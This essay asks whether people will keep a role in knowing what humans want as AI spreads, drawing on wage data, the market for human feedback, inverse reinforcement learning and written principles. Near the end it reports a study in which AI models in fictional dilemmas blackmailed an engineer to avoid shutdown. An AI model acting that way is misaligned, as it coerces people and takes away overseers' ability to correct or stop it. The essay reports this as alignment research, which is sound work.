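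Agrawal and colleagues expected machines to learn some human judgment. In the conclusion to their 2018 paper, they note that when a person overrules a machine because she sees a hidden cost, her decision becomes data. After enough cases, the machine may be able to infer when the cost arises, and prediction then replaces judgment. They add that designers could speed this up by having the machine offer predictions more often, so that it can observe more of people's judgments.

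The 2019 paper describes a possible outcome in which machines handle the most common situations, because people have already worked out what to do in them. Machines also handle the rarest situations, because nobody can predict those well enough to improve on a default, which a machine can apply. People handle the situations in between, but others can study the judgments they make there and program them into the machine, so this work may shrink as people do it.

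Agrawal and colleagues suggest three limits to this process. A machine may never see enough examples of a rare event. People may refuse to supply the data it needs because they want privacy. And workers who expect a machine to replace them have an incentive to sabotage its training. The first limit seems weakest where many people face the same choice. Most couples plan only one or two weddings, but a company that works with thousands of couples can learn a lot about what couples tend to like.

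Human judgment may also be wrong. The models assume it is accurate, although Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the psychological evidence that it is biased. If the couple misjudge how they will like the garden 10% of the time, their own thinking gives them a payoff of 3.1, the same as they get from the AI that guesses with 90% accuracy. An AI that predicted how much they would enjoy the day, instead of what they would say beforehand, could then do better than the couple. Smith would answer that his claim is about what people want, which may include things they won't enjoy.

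### Do wages reward specification?

If AI makes judgment more valuable, pay may already show signs of it. An analysis of US occupations that appeared online in 2026 examined whether jobs with more "specification", meaning deciding and directing what others should produce, pay better where AI could do more of the work.

The data came from O*NET, a database of ratings for how important 41 general activities, such as getting information or resolving conflicts, are in each occupation. The author used these ratings to measure how mentally complex each occupation is. To get the specification score, which measures management, the author took the difference between each activity's average importance in managers' jobs and in all other jobs, then removed the part that complexity could explain.

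The analysis then related wages to specification, complexity, a 2021 measure of exposure to AI, and the product of specification and exposure. The coefficient on this product shows whether specification earns a larger premium in more exposed occupations. Its interval for all years together ran from 0.11 to 0.52, entirely above zero, though the intervals for single years reached slightly below zero. The result held when the author left out healthcare. Occupations with many management traits also added 20 million jobs over two decades, while the rest added 5 million. The author called the findings illustrative and not conclusive.

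These results are compatible with the claim that AI raises the value of saying what people want, but only weak evidence for it. The specification score distinguishes managers from other workers after an adjustment for complexity, and one of its five highest-scoring activities is selling to or influencing others. Managers may earn more because they are good at organizing people, because they control larger budgets, or because their high status lets them bargain for more. None of these explanations requires managers to know better than others what customers want.

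Another difficulty is that the exposure measure gives its highest scores to occupations such as actuaries, budget analysts and judges, and its lowest to roofers and meat packers. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), measures of AI exposure released since 2020 tend to rise with both salary and complexity. The wage analysis controls for complexity, but not for the possibility that the premium for managing is larger in complex fields. If directing a team of actuaries has always paid a larger premium than directing a team of roofers, the coefficient would be positive even if AI had no effect on wages. A better test would be whether the premium has grown fastest where firms have adopted AI.

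A comparison over time gives less support. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) used a language model to score all 19,265 task descriptions in O*NET by whether they involve producing something or judging whether it is correct and fit for use. Among white-collar occupations, those with more production work have had slower job growth in every period studied since 2012, with no detectable change in this pattern after 2022. Between 2019 and 2025, occupations with a share of production work 10 percentage points higher had about 7% less employment growth. But this mostly reflects differences between broad families of jobs, such as office support and health. Within families, the gap shrinks to about 1.4% and is no longer statistically significant.

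In Gan's data, average pay also grew slightly faster in occupations with more production work, by about 1% over the six years for each additional 10 percentage points of production work. We would expect the opposite if judging had become scarce and valuable. Gan warns that the averages may mislead, because they rise when the worst-paid workers leave an occupation, even if nobody gets a raise. He also suggests that people learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs could reduce the number of good judges years later, but he has not been able to test this.

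Other research suggests that the premium may have little to do with specification. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, project from a model of the US labor market that AI will raise the return to social skills and lower the return to analytical ones. The premium on a score that gives weight to influencing others would partly reflect that higher return to social skills. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, find that wages in occupations near the top of the range of AI exposure have fallen 4.9% relative to wages in those near the bottom, with no detectable change in employment. So even if specification earns a premium in exposed occupations, pay there seems to be falling behind pay elsewhere.

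### The market for human feedback

AI developers also buy human judgment directly. At first they mostly paid people to label data or rate chatbots' answers, and used the ratings to train models to give answers that people preferred. According to a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, published in a Chinese version by 新智元, chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but remained unreliable. They did much better at programming, where a computer can test whether the code runs. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write equally strict tests for other work, such as financial analysis and advertising copy, and have spent billions of dollars doing so.

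Dzieza describes a writer he calls Katya, who lost her job in content marketing to ChatGPT. She went to work for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. Along with several hundred others, she made up questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been canceled.

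Lists like Katya's specify values directly and turn a vague task into one that a program can score. A developer can reuse the same list in any number of training runs without asking her again, so steady employment requires a continuing supply of new things to specify.

Mercor said in early 2026 that about 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week, which is a lot for one company but tiny next to a US labor force of about 170 million. A few months earlier, it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. Earnings would therefore average about $350 a week per person. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings across the industry and a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. At that rate, $350 is seven hours' work, so this is probably a side job for most of these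 people.

Experts make up a growing part of the market for data work. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for some physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, and LinkedIn ranks data annotator fourth among the fastest-growing US jobs. People with a general education can also find work writing questions and evaluation materials. Mercor's job advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week, on a contract that may end early.

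Pay for AI training work varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives median rates for US roles in law, medicine and finance of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that Chinese platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay 100 to 500 yuan for a task that can take hours, and keep broad rights to reuse the work.

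Workers also earn less than advertised rates suggest, because they spend time waiting for tasks. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training and sudden loss of work among the problems of US data workers. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a passage from Dzieza's feature in which experts celebrate when new work arrives at seven in the evening, then swap advice on staying awake to do it.

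The best evidence that scarce judgment earns more comes from *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a study of over 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies experts to AI developers. On average, the professionals earned 15 to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50% for the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. Part of the gap remained after adjusting for differences in field, credentials and experience. The best-paid tasks included legal questions without a direct precedent and unusual medical cases.

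Esposito and Zhang expect this demand to last, because models soon master existing tests and developers then need harder ones. If they are right, people will have to keep writing new lists of criteria. But they also argue that very few people, an "evaluative 1%", can write tests hard enough for the best models. This would support good jobs for a small elite, but it gives little reason to expect them for everyone else.

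Most of this work also draws more on professional skill than on knowledge of what people want. A civil rights attorney earns $400 an hour because she can tell whether an argument would stand up in court. She may also know what a frightened client would want from a settlement, but the rates don't show how much of her pay is for that.

Current rates for training AI also don't show what a lawyer's judgment would earn if AI did the rest of her work. A lawyer with paying clients won't train AI for much less than they pay her, so developers have to match her usual income. The premiums on micro1 fit this pattern, since they are modest additions to what people earn in their main jobs. If AI drove down legal fees, developers could hire the same lawyer for less, even if her judgment were just as useful to them.

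The market also weakens one of the limits that Agrawal and colleagues suggested, the need for willing trainers. Employees might well sabotage a machine that was learning to replace them, but developers can hire trainers from outside the firm, often people who have already lost the job the machine is learning. Katya was uneasy about teaching AI to do her old work, but she needed money for a new apartment, and refusing would not have brought her job back.

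## Whether knowing human values is a well-defined task

Developers paid Katya to turn a vague task into a list of criteria that a program could score. If they can do the same for knowing what people want, the case for a lasting human role faces a dilemma. If there is a standard for getting human values right, knowing them looks like a well-defined task, and the argument's first premise is that AI can do all well-defined tasks. If there is no such standard, nothing makes one answer better than another, so it is unclear what it means to say that people know human values better than AI does.

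Suppose Helen, who is 84 and lives alone, has broken her hip. She could go home with a paid carer, move into a care home, or move in with her daughter Anna. The family asks a human care planner and an AI which option would suit her best. Developers can train an AI on any evidence that eventually shows which adviser was right. If no such evidence ever appears, the planner can't claim to be right more often than the AI.

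Smith could accept the first half of the dilemma and rely on comparative advantage, but people would then have a role because the AI's time is more valuable elsewhere, not because they have special knowledge of themselves.

Developers don't need a written definition of a good old age if someone can reliably say whether each plan is good. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that older software automates what people can specify, while newer software automates what they can verify. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank solutions. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

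*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that even with a perfect way to check outputs, people still have to specify what they want, because knowing whether an output is correct doesn't tell anyone what the correct output is. An AI can get around this by proposing plans and learning which ones pass. But the person it is planning for won't review ten thousand proposals, so the AI would have to learn mostly from other people's judgments.

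### Five possible standards

"What Helen wants" can mean several things. The IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in treating instructions, preferences, interests and values as different targets for AI. Helen may instruct Anna not to call the doctor, prefer her own bed, have an interest in letting her hip heal, and value her independence. We could use at least five standards to judge which adviser was right about her.

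| Standard | Right answer | Who can observe it, and when | Can developers score a machine on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice | The option Helen picks | Anyone present, the same day | Yes, cheaply |
| Rating | The plan she rates highest when she reads it | Helen, within minutes, and anyone she tells | Yes, cheaply |
| Later satisfaction | The option that will leave her most satisfied | Helen, after months or years, and only for the option she took | Yes, but slowly and with gaps |
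| Reflective endorsement | What she would approve of after learning more and thinking it through | Nobody directly | Only against a stand-in |
| Collective decision | What the family decides together | The whole family, when they meet | Yes, once they agree on a procedure |

Helen's next choice fits Wei's list best. She makes it only once, but other patients make similar choices every day. But she may choose the care home because the hospital needs her bed, or because she is afraid of being a burden to Anna. Social media companies have a similar problem when they judge what users want by their clicks. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, found that ranking a feed by what users say they want is a promising complement to ranking it by engagement. Participants suggested that platforms rely on engagement because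 it suits their incentives.

Ratings let Helen say what she thinks, but she has to judge a plan before she has lived with it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about the products. The researchers had trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after a conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Shoppers at first rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the first version but was 3.71 for the second. The regret rate was 64% with the first version and 23% with the second.

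An early rating depends partly on how the person expects things to turn out, so a chatbot can raise its rating by making that person too optimistic. An AI trained on families' first impressions might learn to describe care homes too favorably. *Preferences*, from the online textbook AI Safety Book, notes that human feedback becomes infeasible when tasks are too complex for people to judge. Anna, for example, might be unable to assess a plan that combined her mother's medicines, savings and likely decline over ten years.

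Measuring later satisfaction avoids the forecast, but Helen can live out only one of the three options. Comparing many patients shows which option tends to work, but that option may not work for her. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly argues that matching a population's values doesn't establish how well an AI system fits the values of the person using it. Satisfaction can also adjust to circumstances. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's argument that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. After a year in the care home, Helen may be satisfied partly because she has stopped expecting to have a garden.

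Smith would reject satisfaction as a test because he claims only that people know what they want. Helen may want to go home even though she would be happier with company in the care home, and she would not be mistaken about what she wants.

This distinction protects Smith's argument from the evidence that people predict their own happiness badly. But in a footnote to his Noahpinion essay, he equates desire with what economists call marginal utility, which they usually infer from people's choices. If choices are the standard, knowing what Helen wants is about as easy to score as any task involving people. To keep that task out of premise 1, Smith needs a sense of wanting that goes deeper than choices.

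Reflective endorsement is the obvious candidate. AI Safety Book defines idealized preferences as those a person would hold with perfect information and judgment, which nobody has. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the idea more practical by asking whether the person supports what happened, given her preferences at a chosen later date. The answer depends on the date. Helen might regret the move after three months, approve of it after a year, and regret it again when her closest friend in the home dies. *Constructive Alignment* mentions alternatives, such as requiring her approval over a whole period, and acknowledges that such choices are partly ethical.

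Once someone has made that choice, developers can score a machine against it. They could also use a stand-in, such as what patients say after a day with a doctor, a social worker and a resident of the home. But more reflection doesn't always lead toward a single answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values can change without the people becoming better informed. If Helen comes to care more about company than independence, it isn't obvious that her later view should replace her earlier one.

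If the standard is the family's decision, the answer can depend on how they count votes. Suppose five relatives, including Helen, rank the options. Three put Helen's home first, Anna's house second and the care home last. The other two put Anna's house first, the care home second and Helen's home last. By a majority of first choices, Helen goes home. But under the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, Anna's house wins by 7 points to 6. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual method of training AI on ratings pooled from many people is equivalent to the Borda count, so developers who use that method have chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realizing it.

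*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if people disagree about the right output for the same input, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same case can be perfectly accurate. If three relatives would approve a plan and two would reject it, the checker must be wrong about at least two of them. The same limit applies to a human planner who can give only one verdict. Judgments can still be scored when people disagree. *EigenBench* (2025) found that language models' judgments of kindness differed from people's about as much as people's differed from one another.

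A compromise may also represent nobody's values. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that one moderate answer can hide clusters of people whose values are incompatible. For example, six months at Anna's followed by the care home might fall between the relatives' views but be a plan none of them would choose.

### Preferences and the values behind them

Choices, ratings and votes all record preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences do not fully capture what people value. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct preferences from reasons and richer concepts, such as health, beauty or honesty. In the model Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then decides.

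Suppose Helen prefers a care home with a garden to one without. She may want to grow vegetables, or she may want somewhere quiet to sit. She would make the same choice for either reason, but a noisy roof terrace with planters would suit her only if she wanted to grow vegetables. A machine that had recorded her choice but not her reason couldn't determine whether to suggest a home with such a terrace.

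Some values may also not be comparable on a single scale. A utility function gives each option a number, so any two options are either equal or one is better than the other. Helen may think that neither her own home nor the care home is better, without thinking them equal. If she thought them equal, a small discount at the care home would make her prefer it, but it doesn't. Giving each option a single number can't represent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such numbers for narrow decisions like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against quality, but not as a summary of what someone values across her life.

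They also observe that the ratings used to train chatbots usually measure something narrower than a person's overall preferences, such as whether a response followed instructions. They would treat preferences as evidence and align a general-purpose assistant with a standard of good assistance that the people affected have agreed on.

Much of the research on aligning AI with human values does not draw this distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, yet 90% treated values as measurable. These figures are rough, because the reviewers sampled papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, which tilts the sample toward preferences, and they agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined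 values. Even so, researchers can hardly show that a machine has learned human values if they haven't said what values are.

This criticism weakens the less demanding standards for knowing someone's values more than it weakens the case that AI can know them. If Helen's reasons matter, developers can test whether an AI predicts her choice among care homes she has never seen, or whether it can give reasons that she recognizes as her own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggested that language models may learn the approximate meaning of many evaluative concepts from human writing, although in 2024 they thought these systems would not model a person well on their own. A human planner also has to work from what Helen says and does. If anyone has an advantage because values involve more than preferences, it is Helen, and perhaps the people who have known her longest.

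### Does knowing values require complete understanding?

In Scientific American, Tuncdogan and Acar called the feedback provider's job the last one because a machine that completely understood people could do every other job too. Their argument is about the order in which jobs disappear, so the last job could end centuries from now or a month after the second-to-last. To conclude that humans will always keep that job, one would also have to assume that complete understanding is impossible, which Tuncdogan and Acar do not believe.

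It is also doubtful that a machine that understands people could do everything they do. It might know exactly how Helen likes to be helped out of bed but have no arms to help her. Her nurse would then still have a job after the feedback provider had lost his.

A bigger problem is that knowing someone's values doesn't seem to require understanding them completely. Anna can choose well for her mother, Helen, without being able to predict how Helen would play a hand of bridge. The care planner knows far less about Helen than Anna does and still gives useful advice. To replace the planner, an AI only needs to know what Helen wants as well as the planner does.

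Values are arguably involved in everything a person does, so Helen's wish to go home may be inseparable from her marriage, her pride and her opinion of the neighbors. Even judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to achieve, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. Knowing values well may therefore take broad competence, which is a reason to expect machines to learn it late. But people with very incomplete knowledge of one another judge each other's values well enough to be paid for it.

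### Answers that take years to arrive

The best defense of human knowledge against the dilemma may be that a standard can exist but be impossible to check in time. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in seconds but would take years to test. Similarly, whether Helen will regret her move in three years has an answer, so one adviser can be better than another at predicting it. But since nobody can check the answer when the family needs it, an AI could master every well-defined task and still do badly at this one.

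This is a way out of the dilemma, but it doesn't show that people have the advantage, because they have to wait for the answer too. As with weddings, a company sees far more cases than any one family. If it advised 5,000 families a year, it would wait three years for its first results and then get 5,000 more every year. It could also start with records of old cases. The delay matters most when conditions are new, for example if robots do much of the caring, because old results may then be a poor guide. People would have an advantage there only if they were better at reasoning from few cases.

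Developers can also try to shorten the wait. Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate what would happen after each purchase, and a language model also replaced the human judge during training. A year in a care home is much harder to simulate than the purchase of a television. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI to keep turning unstructured events into data, so that more can be measured and therefore automated. A reader of *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects AI to take over tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than those that are hard to check for other reasons.

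Firms may automate work even when nobody can check it in time. Catalini and colleagues describe a "runaway risk zone", in which work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and firms have a private incentive to use AI anyway. A hospital might adopt AI care plans because they cost little and families like them at first, even though nobody could tell for years whether the plans were good. Experienced planners might know better than the AI and still lose their jobs because they couldn't prove it.

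### Verdicts that settle the matter

Another assumption behind the dilemma is that a verdict describes something that was already true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that in some hard choices a person's reasons don't settle what to do, and that an act of will, such as resolving to pursue a career, can itself be a reason. Suppose Helen has heard all the advice and finds neither her own home nor the care home better. She decides to go home and commits to making it work. Going home is now right for her, partly because she has chosen it.

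Before she decided, there was no fact about which option was better, and so no standard by which either adviser could be right. Her verdict still counts in a way that theirs do not. More data would not have helped the AI, because the fact it needed did not yet exist. This reply is therefore stronger than the one about delay, which weakens as results come in.

But it changes what the original claim means. Helen didn't know better than the AI what she wanted, because there was nothing to know until she decided. As with the bride's verdict on the joke, the AI could still have predicted what she would say. If it had correctly predicted her choice and booked the carer without asking, she would have got the option she was going to choose without having chosen it. Whether that wrongs her depends on who has the right to decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should help a person make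 an informed choice in such cases rather than pretend to know which option is best.

The reply also applies to only some of what people want. Helen can easily compare two pharmacies or say when she would like lunch, and a machine can learn these preferences. In harder cases, such as where she should live, only Helen or someone entitled to act for her can settle the question. A care planner can help her think it through but can't settle it for her. The reply therefore gives no reason to expect paid work in knowing what other people want.

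## How machines learn what people want, and what behaviour leaves open

Helen prefers one pharmacy to another, and a care planner can find out which by asking her or by noticing where she goes. A machine also has to infer what people want from their choices, ratings or words, which researchers call value learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described an early form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers supply a reward function and the machine works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the machine observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible.

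Suppose Nora, a smoker, walks past two shops in the rain every morning to reach a third that sells her brand. If she is choosing well, the brand must be worth more to her than staying dry. A machine that only copied her route would fail if the third shop closed, but one that had inferred what she wanted could look for another shop that sold the brand. This is why researchers often prefer machines to learn rewards rather than copy behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a reward function as a compact account of someone's preferences that remains useful when circumstances change a little.

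A complete rule for what to do in each situation is called a policy. Let V(π, R) be the total reward that a policy π can expect to earn under the reward function R. If Nora's policy π is the best available to her, then

V(π, R) ≥ V(π′, R) for every other policy π′.

The machine has to find an R that satisfies all these inequalities, but far too many do. If R is zero everywhere, for example, all policies earn the same reward, so Nora's is as good as any. Researchers therefore add a second criterion. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, lists several they have tried. One is to pick the reward function under which the observed policy earns more than the alternatives by the widest margin.

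### Allowing for mistakes

People don't always choose what is best for them, so most researchers now assume that they choose better options more often. In the usual model, the chance of an action a rises exponentially with its value V(a):

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. Suppose Nora smokes on nine out of ten of her breaks at work. With β = 1, a machine using this model would infer that smoking is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than not smoking.

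With only two options this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which AI developers use to learn from comparisons. If two answers from a chatbot have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 75% of comparisons, and B to C in 75%. Each gap in score is then ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap between A and C is twice that, so the model predicts that people would prefer A to C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Developers then train a separate AI, called a reward model or preference model, to predict such scores for answers that no person has seen.

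Both models treat mistakes as random, which is a weakness because a mistake that someone makes every day doesn't average out over many choices the way random ones do. If Nora is right that she wants to quit, she makes the same mistake on nine breaks out of ten, and the machine records it as a strong preference for cigarettes.

One remedy is to program the machine to allow for particular human mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention that Evans and colleagues have inferred people's preferences together with particular biases. One of these is hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience in which a benefit or harm d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full size. Suppose a cigarette gives Nora pleasure worth 3 at once and does her harm worth 5 the next day, with k = 1. When the packet is in front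 of her, the pleasure counts for 3 and the harm for 2.5, so she smokes. When she thinks about a cigarette a week from now, the pleasure counts for 3/8, or 0.38, and the harm for 5/9, or 0.56, so she resolves not to smoke it.

A machine whose model of her included this bias could infer from her resolutions and lapses that she loses more from smoking than she gains. But somebody would first have to decide that her impatience is a bias rather than part of what she wants.

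### Opposite wants behind the same behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann show that no amount of observation can replace this decision. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into behavior and contains all her biases. Her policy is then

π = p(R).

The machine observes only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows π perfectly, so it can predict what she would do in any situation and would learn nothing more by watching her. They prove that even then, every possible reward function is consistent with π. For any π and any reward function R, there is a planner that turns R into π, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π.

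Among the many explanations of Nora's behavior are these four.

| How Nora chooses | What she wants | How a machine could help her |
|---|---|---|
| She always does what she wants most | To smoke, and to tell people she wants to quit | Buy her cigarettes |
| She always does what she wants least | Not to smoke, and never to mention quitting | Take her cigarettes away and change the subject |
| She acts on habit alone | Nothing | It can't |
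| She plans fairly well but gives in to cravings | To quit | Help her quit |

Nora's statement that she wants to quit doesn't show which explanation is right. Speaking is also behavior, and each explanation accounts for everything she says as well as her smoking.

Most people would dismiss the first three explanations as far-fetched. Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the evidence equally well, so a machine might do the same. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. No explanation that fits can be much simpler than the behavior itself, since applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behavior.

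The first three explanations are barely longer than this minimum. The first gives a reward of 1 to whatever Nora does and 0 to anything else, and adds a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The second reverses both the reward and the planner. The third consists of Nora's behavior and a reward of zero. The fourth is longer because it has to separate her wants from her mistakes, and her behavior doesn't contain that information. A machine that looks for the simplest explanation will therefore tend to find a useless one. Even if it considered only elaborate explanations, reversing both the planner and the reward in the fourth would produce another of almost the same length, in which Nora wants the opposite.

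This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof that every reward function fits. A program's length depends on the computer language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. But whoever designed that language would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

The standard model of choice has the same ambiguity. Only the product βV affects the probabilities, so a person with β = −1 and all her values reversed would behave exactly like a person with β = 1. Researchers assume that β is positive. Without that assumption, people's choice of answer A would be no evidence that they liked it.

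Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. If "knowing what we want" means predicting what people will choose or say, the result doesn't rule it out. The machine in the theorem already predicts this perfectly, and all four explanations give the same predictions. The explanations differ only when the machine has to act for Nora's benefit.

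### Ways around the theorem

Some researchers hope to explain biases away by assuming that people do the best they can with limited time and brainpower, perhaps in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also assume that people's goals are roughly what evolution selects for, which they plainly aren't.

Another approach is to learn the planner from cases where people's wants are already known. Researchers could show a machine the behaviour of 1,000 smokers, tell it what each of them wants, and let it learn how their behaviour falls short of those wants. It could then apply this to Nora, if she errs in the same way. This may work well, but someone has to say what the 1,000 smokers want.

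A third reply is that the necessary assumptions may be very modest. If we assume only that people mean what they say more often than they mean the opposite, the second explanation in the table becomes very unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a machine needs some assumption it can't get from observation, but not that it needs many or that people must keep supplying them.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reaches the same difficulty in a different way. He describes a plan in which an AI observes what a user says and does, infers her preferences, and then tries to improve the world according to them, asking questions as it goes. He considers it a major advantage that researchers can start building and testing such systems now. But he also considers the case where the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete record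 of what the user would do in every situation.

A machine could use the record to act exactly as Nora would, but if it managed her shopping this way, it would buy the cigarettes. Christiano points out that the hard part is finding a policy better than the one the machine is learning from. To do that, the machine has to know which of Nora's actions are mistakes, and the record doesn't show this. A chess program can study a weak player's games and still learn to beat him, because the rules define winning. Nora's life has no such rules, so a machine can do better than her only to the extent that it can identify her mistakes.

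### Do people escape the problem?

These arguments apply to anyone who watches someone else, not only to machines, so they don't support Smith's claim that people will always know best what people want. Nora's sister has seen only a small part of Nora's behavior, far less than the machine in the theorem, but she doesn't doubt that Nora wants to quit and finds it hard. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues observe that people routinely infer one another's goals even from actions that fail. For example, passers-by can tell that a man pulling at the locked door of a bank wants to go in.

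Nora's sister assumes that people who say they want to quit usually mean it, that a craving can make someone abandon a plan, and that she and Nora are much alike. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and conclude that they must share normative assumptions. People therefore start with an advantage, because they already hold the assumptions that a machine can't deduce from behaviour. Whether they keep it depends on whether a machine can acquire those assumptions in some other way.

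Researchers can build some human limitations into a program's assumptions by hand. Tan and colleagues designed a program that assumes people plan a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. When someone walks into a dead end, the program can infer that she didn't plan far enough ahead. A program that assumed perfect planning would have to infer that she wanted to be there.

Language models probably pick up many more from human writing. The text they learn from includes many accounts of people who tried to stop smoking, failed, and were angry with themselves. To predict how such a story continues, a model has to learn how writers distinguish what people want from what they do. Anthropic's work on a "persona selection model" offers some evidence that models learn a great deal about people this way. Anthropic argues that human-like behavior largely appears in AI assistants by default, so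 developers do not have to instill it. However, an assistant can sound human without being a good judge of what people want.

Writing is behavior too, so the theorem also covers everything people have written. Under one possible explanation, all of it is misleading. Developers don't have to refute that explanation, any more than Nora's sister does. They only have to decide that a machine should treat what people ordinarily say about wants and mistakes as good evidence. That decision is a normative assumption, and it can be stated in a sentence. So the theorem guarantees people a part in specifying values, though that part may be very small.

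Text helps less where people's assumptions conflict. If choices are the standard, as Smith's definition of desire suggests, Nora wants to smoke and her sister is wrong. Some economists do model addiction as a rational choice. A model trained on both economics and advice columns can explain either view of Nora, but more text won't settle which one to act on, for the model or for a human adviser.

### From comparisons to written principles

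Developers first gave AI systems these assumptions indirectly, through examples. In training from human feedback, people compare answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and developers train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Each comparison reveals little, so developers need many. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. In 2023, Meta reported collecting more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models.

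Like Helen's choice of a care home with a garden, a comparison doesn't include the reason for it, so a reward model's training data doesn't show whether people preferred a long, accurate answer for its accuracy or its length.

In late 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which people write down principles and an AI applies them. The AI drafts an answer, criticizes it using one of the principles, and rewrites it. In a later stage, an AI also judges which of two answers fits a principle better, a comparison that people made in earlier methods. In the first version, Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 principles about avoiding harm. These took up about a page and replaced tens of thousands of human comparisons. The researchers still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness.

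Written principles can also settle what examples leave open. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on AI-generated documents about a specification, a written account of how a model should behave, before training them on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. The examples fitted more than one set of values, which shows that developers meet the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described in practice.

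### Training on reasons

Anthropic has since tried to teach its models why some actions are better than others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models had been trained in good conduct almost entirely on ordinary chats, and that training didn't carry over well to situations where the model acted on its own with software tools.

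Kutasov and colleagues think the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. Models also learn what people want from this writing. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

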